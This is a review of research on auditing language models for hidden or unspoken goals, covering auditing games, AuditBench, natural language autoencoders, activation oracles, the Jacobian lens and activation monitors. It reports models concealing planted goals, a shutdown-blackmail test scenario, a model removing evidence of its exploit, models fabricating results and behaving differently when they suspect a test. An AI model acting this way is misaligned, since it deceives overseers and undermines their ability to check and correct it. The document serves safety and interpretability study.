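In an auditing game, investigators look for something planted in a model without being told what it is. In the best-known one, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the goal. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques used, and Szablewski and colleagues describe teams identifying the goal by inspecting active features. This is good evidence that features can lead people to an answer they weren't given. It doesn't show that the teams needed features, since they had other techniques.

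Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI agents as investigators. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

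| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

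The best tools didn't use the model's internals. Tools that did, including sparse autoencoders, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one case in which autoencoders did help. The agent found a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features, some of which related to AI governance. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur about once in 130 comparisons, and the study made 56 such comparisons for autoencoders alone. The model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools. The link between the features and the agent's questions makes it believable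 that the features helped, but a test on new models would be fairer.

Some tools gave the agents false expectations. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents then investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents also sometimes found relevant evidence but still missed the problem. Features for programming problems were active in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agents asked general coding questions and didn't discover the cheating.

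Model diffing has since improved some of these results. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. This greatly increased success on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly helped on models that had learned it from example conversations. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have yet to build tools that look inside models and give such agents an exceptional advantage.

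### Goals that nobody planted

A planted answer protects against confirmation bias because someone chose it before the investigation began. The investigators can't reword a wrong guess until it fits, and missing the answer counts as a failure. In most other feature research, the person who proposes a label also decides whether the evidence supports it.

The protection is incomplete if investigators can make many guesses. An agent that never spoke to the target could list ten common worries about AI, such as flattery and self-promotion. If the list included three of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, the agent would score 21%, close to the 22.2% that the tools averaged on the hardest models. Running the agents without access to the target would measure how well they score by guessing alone. Auditing models with nothing planted would show how often a tool leads to a false report, although Sheshadri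 and colleagues point out that even the original model may have quirks.

Investigators in these games also know that there is something to find, which they wouldn't know when examining a new commercial model. They may also have no earlier version of that model for comparison, and Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results from tools that had an earlier version to compare against. A goal that developed gradually over a long and varied training process might also leave no single direction to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

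Somebody had to think of each planted behaviour before training it into a model, so the planted behaviours are themselves a list. Finding all 14 shows that a tool can find behaviours the investigator didn't know about, but the person who planted them did. The test cannot include a goal that nobody has thought of, so the success rate on planted goals may be a poor estimate of the chance of finding such a goal if a model developed one.

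## Describing activations in open text

An investigator looking for a goal that nobody has thought of needs a tool that isn't limited to a list of concepts. Several recent methods avoid this limit by turning activations into words, usually whole sentences. The sentences can describe anything, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

### From activations to text and back

Anthropic researchers introduced one such method, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. If $V(h)$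 is the text written about activations $h$, and $R$ is the reconstructor, training makes this error as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. The researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the average squared error is 3, that share is 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

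This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

Expectation enters at this first stage because the prompt told Opus to focus on what a language model reading the text "must be 'thinking about'". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text, which has no assistant whose motives Opus could guess at, instead of chats, but they didn't study the problem carefully. A verbaliser may write as if it were reporting thoughts partly because it learned to do so from Opus.

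### What a good reconstruction proves

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations. The text may still be wrong about what they do. Suppose a passage describes a sapphire mine, and the verbaliser writes "a blue gem in a museum". If the model's activations are similar for gems in mines and gems in museums, the invented museum will hardly affect the reconstruction score.

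The descriptions often include invented details. One description of a line of verse about a carrot quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

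Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on such details, using a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The study rescaled the cosine similarity between the original activations $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $c$ is the average similarity when reconstructions are paired with the wrong activations, so a score of 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The descriptions scored 0.84. When Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, the score fell detectably for only about 2% of 1,517 claims.

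The true share is probably higher, because in a control where a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28% of the time. But even if the method misses specific claims at the same rate, the share would be only about 7%. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the score largely intact, while hiding their content words destroyed it, so the score mainly reflects the descriptions' gist.

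Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two copies developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. For example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a key. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use these codes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes in the Claude autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions. These tests should expose a code that depends on exact wording or order. They could miss a code based on a false statement, because a false mention of a mirror keeps its meaning in French. Testing the descriptions on a separately trained reconstructor would also be useful.

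### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in simulated situations before releasing them, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model recognised tests without writing that it did.

In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run it chose not to, and its written reasoning didn't mention that the scenario might be a test. But one description of its activations included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

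To measure this, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted the model as aware of being tested if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was below 1%, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

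These percentages depend on how many descriptions the researchers read. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, researchers would flag 26% of transcripts by reading 50 descriptions of each, and 70% by reading 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparisons, and say it doesn't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

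Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should change. The measure was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one.

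Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts, or of benchmark formatting, would have changed in the same way. A similar problem may affect one of the controls, where the measure flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. The descriptions may have reflected the topic of the text, as a "deception" feature can respond to an article about fraud. The steering result is also weak evidence that the model believes it is being tested. The researchers made the steering direction from a prompt stating that a test was under way, so a working verbaliser should mention tests when they add it, whatever the model believes.

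A more informative experiment would vary whether a prompt looks like a test separately from whether it contains evidence of one. A student might paste an exam question into a real conversation, while a realistic work task might contain a small clue that the company doesn't exist. If the descriptions reflect what the model believes, they should mention testing for the work task but not for the exam question.

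The descriptions can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated. Even descriptions of activations right beside such a statement didn't mention the suspicion. If no description mentions suspicion, that is therefore poor evidence that the model mistook a test for a real situation.

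### Checks outside the description

Descriptions are more convincing when they lead to evidence that someone can check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers guessed that the training data included prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. The guess could easily have been wrong, so finding the examples is good evidence that the descriptions revealed something useful.

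The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

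In another case, the model gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that a belief influences the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations influence the choice, but argue that these activations might represent the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output instead of a belief.

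The researchers then used the method in the auditing game with the model that secretly exploits a reward model's biases. Without access to the training data, AI investigators using a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

This is an improvement, but knowing the answer helped the researchers. They chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but didn't mention reward models. An investigator examining a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They finalized the new rules before grading all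 the runs, which prevented later adjustment.

Results are worse for behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict how changes to a prompt will affect a model. In one example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Agents given natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or models that answer questions about activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

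The natural language descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify what is present without explaining what it does.

### Whose knowledge is it?

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer an investigator's specific questions about them. In their example, a model has learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without using it, and the oracle reveals both the goal and the word.

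The wording of a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. In one version they asked why the assistant had answered as it did, and in another they asked whether it had done so "out of ethical concern". The oracle may answer yes to the second because the explanation is plausible, even if the activations contain no sign of it. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because the researcher doesn't ask it about anything in particular.

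A model that describes activations can also use what it learned in its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3 averaged 64% correct after being trained to interpret another copy's activations, and did equally well when given the original text instead. An older method that needs no training scored 38%. Good results on such questions are therefore not evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the text.

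They then taught one copy of the model facts about made-up people and asked another copy about them. In the first version, each person's details fitted the associations of their name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details, and in the third they invented both the people and the details. These are the scores for country of origin:

| Facts the first copy had learned | Second copy reads the activations | Model reads only the text |
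|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Wholly invented | 0% | 0% |

The drop from 72% to 3% suggests that the second copy was mostly guessing from the names. When Li and colleagues reversed the experiment, so that only the describing model had learned the invented facts, it gave "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing could explain part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the answers couldn't have come from the other model's knowledge.

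*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and then answers from that text. Its answer may be correct, but an investigator could have got it by reading the transcript.

Some later results are harder to explain this way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3-8B that had each learned a secret word. The verbaliser was built from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which hadn't learned the words, and was applied to activations from before the model began its reply. Some descriptions still revealed the word, so the information must have come from the activations.

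Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. They conclude that the descriptions reveal knowledge that Qwen has but can't report. Part of the advantage may have come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model that wrote the descriptions the verbaliser first learned from. To check this, researchers could train another copy of Qwen on the same descriptions but give it the text instead of the activations.

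The source of the knowledge also matters in Anthropic's auditing game, where the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. The verbaliser could have mentioned reward-model bias from its own training, whatever the activations contained. The clue was correct and might still satisfy an auditor, but it doesn't establish that the model represented reward models at that token.

### The Jacobian lens

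The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, produces single words instead of sentences. It finds words that a layer's activations make the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next. The researchers compare these words to a "global workspace", which MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes as a proposed system in the brain that makes some information available for report and reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan to go shopping, which a person can describe, unlike the automatic adjustments that maintain posture.

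A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get $\bar J$. It then applies the average to the current activations and converts the result into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, just as the model does at its last layer:

$$\text{scores} = W\,\text{norm}(\bar J h)$$

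Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W$ is the table it uses to turn its final activations into token scores. Because $\bar J$ is an average, the scores show what such activations usually lead to, which may differ from their effect in the current text.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions give very noisy results that distort the average. Suppose a small change in the activations raises the score for "blue" by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at three positions but lowers it by 3.0 at a fourth. The average is −0.3, although the change usually favours "blue". Without the fourth position, the average is 0.6. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate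 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

The new version also filters "spurious" words from the lens's output. This can make the results easier to read, but it gives researchers' expectations another way to affect them. Suppose the lens lists "blue", "waves" and "lawsuit" for a sentence about the sea. Removing "lawsuit" makes the list look much more coherent, but that word might have been the only sign of something unexpected. Tests that check whether the lens finds a known intermediate step wouldn't reveal this loss. Filtering would be safer if researchers fixed a rule in advance, such as removing words that also appear for random activations, and published the unfiltered list as well.

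The lens also reintroduces a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, although a very long one. A plan that takes a paragraph to explain can appear only as a few related words. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, notes that the space the lens describes is only meant to approximate the model's cognitive space. *J-Space*, another outside account, describes an experiment on how a model uses the fact that a text is in Spanish. The intervention disrupted explicit reports and flexible reasoning but not automatic language processing. A monitor based only on words the model is ready to produce could therefore miss information the model uses automatically.

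### Monitoring what models don't write down

These methods are becoming more important because developers can rely less on a model's written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

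Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore thinks it is now more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

Lindsey adds that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who already knows that a model misbehaved will naturally look for a motive. For example, Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had written. This was interpreted in descriptions of its activations as an attempt to avoid detection, but someone reading only the transcript might have guessed the same. The interpretation would be better supported if the verbaliser didn't also produce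 descriptions of avoiding detection when a model deleted temporary files for innocent reasons.

Bazzani and Mossing included a comparison of this kind in a test for fabrication. They gave Qwen office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. A judge then checked the descriptions for signs that the model represented the result as invented. It found such signs in about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without fabrication. Even at that low rate, someone who reads 1,000 descriptions of honest work would find about ten apparent admissions, and might quote the most striking one.

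Anthropic advises reading descriptions for recurring themes instead of single claims, and confirming findings with other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. But repetition is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because neighbouring tokens have related activations and the same verbaliser can make the same mistake about all of them.

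Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. The training may therefore make descriptions more accurate about the text but not about the model's motives, and readers could wrongly trust claims about motives because the claims about the text are accurate.

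Investigators also have to choose which parts of a transcript to describe, because describing every token takes so much computation. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million. Averaging activations over several tokens reduces the computation, but the best number of tokens depends on what the investigator is looking for. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging over more tokens made secret words harder to detect. It made fabrications easier to detect, until the average extended beyond the fabricated passage.

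Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better monitor. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, all results improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some later got worse while the reconstructions kept improving. They recommend testing these tools on a wide range of tasks, especially ones that resemble real audits but have answers researchers can check.
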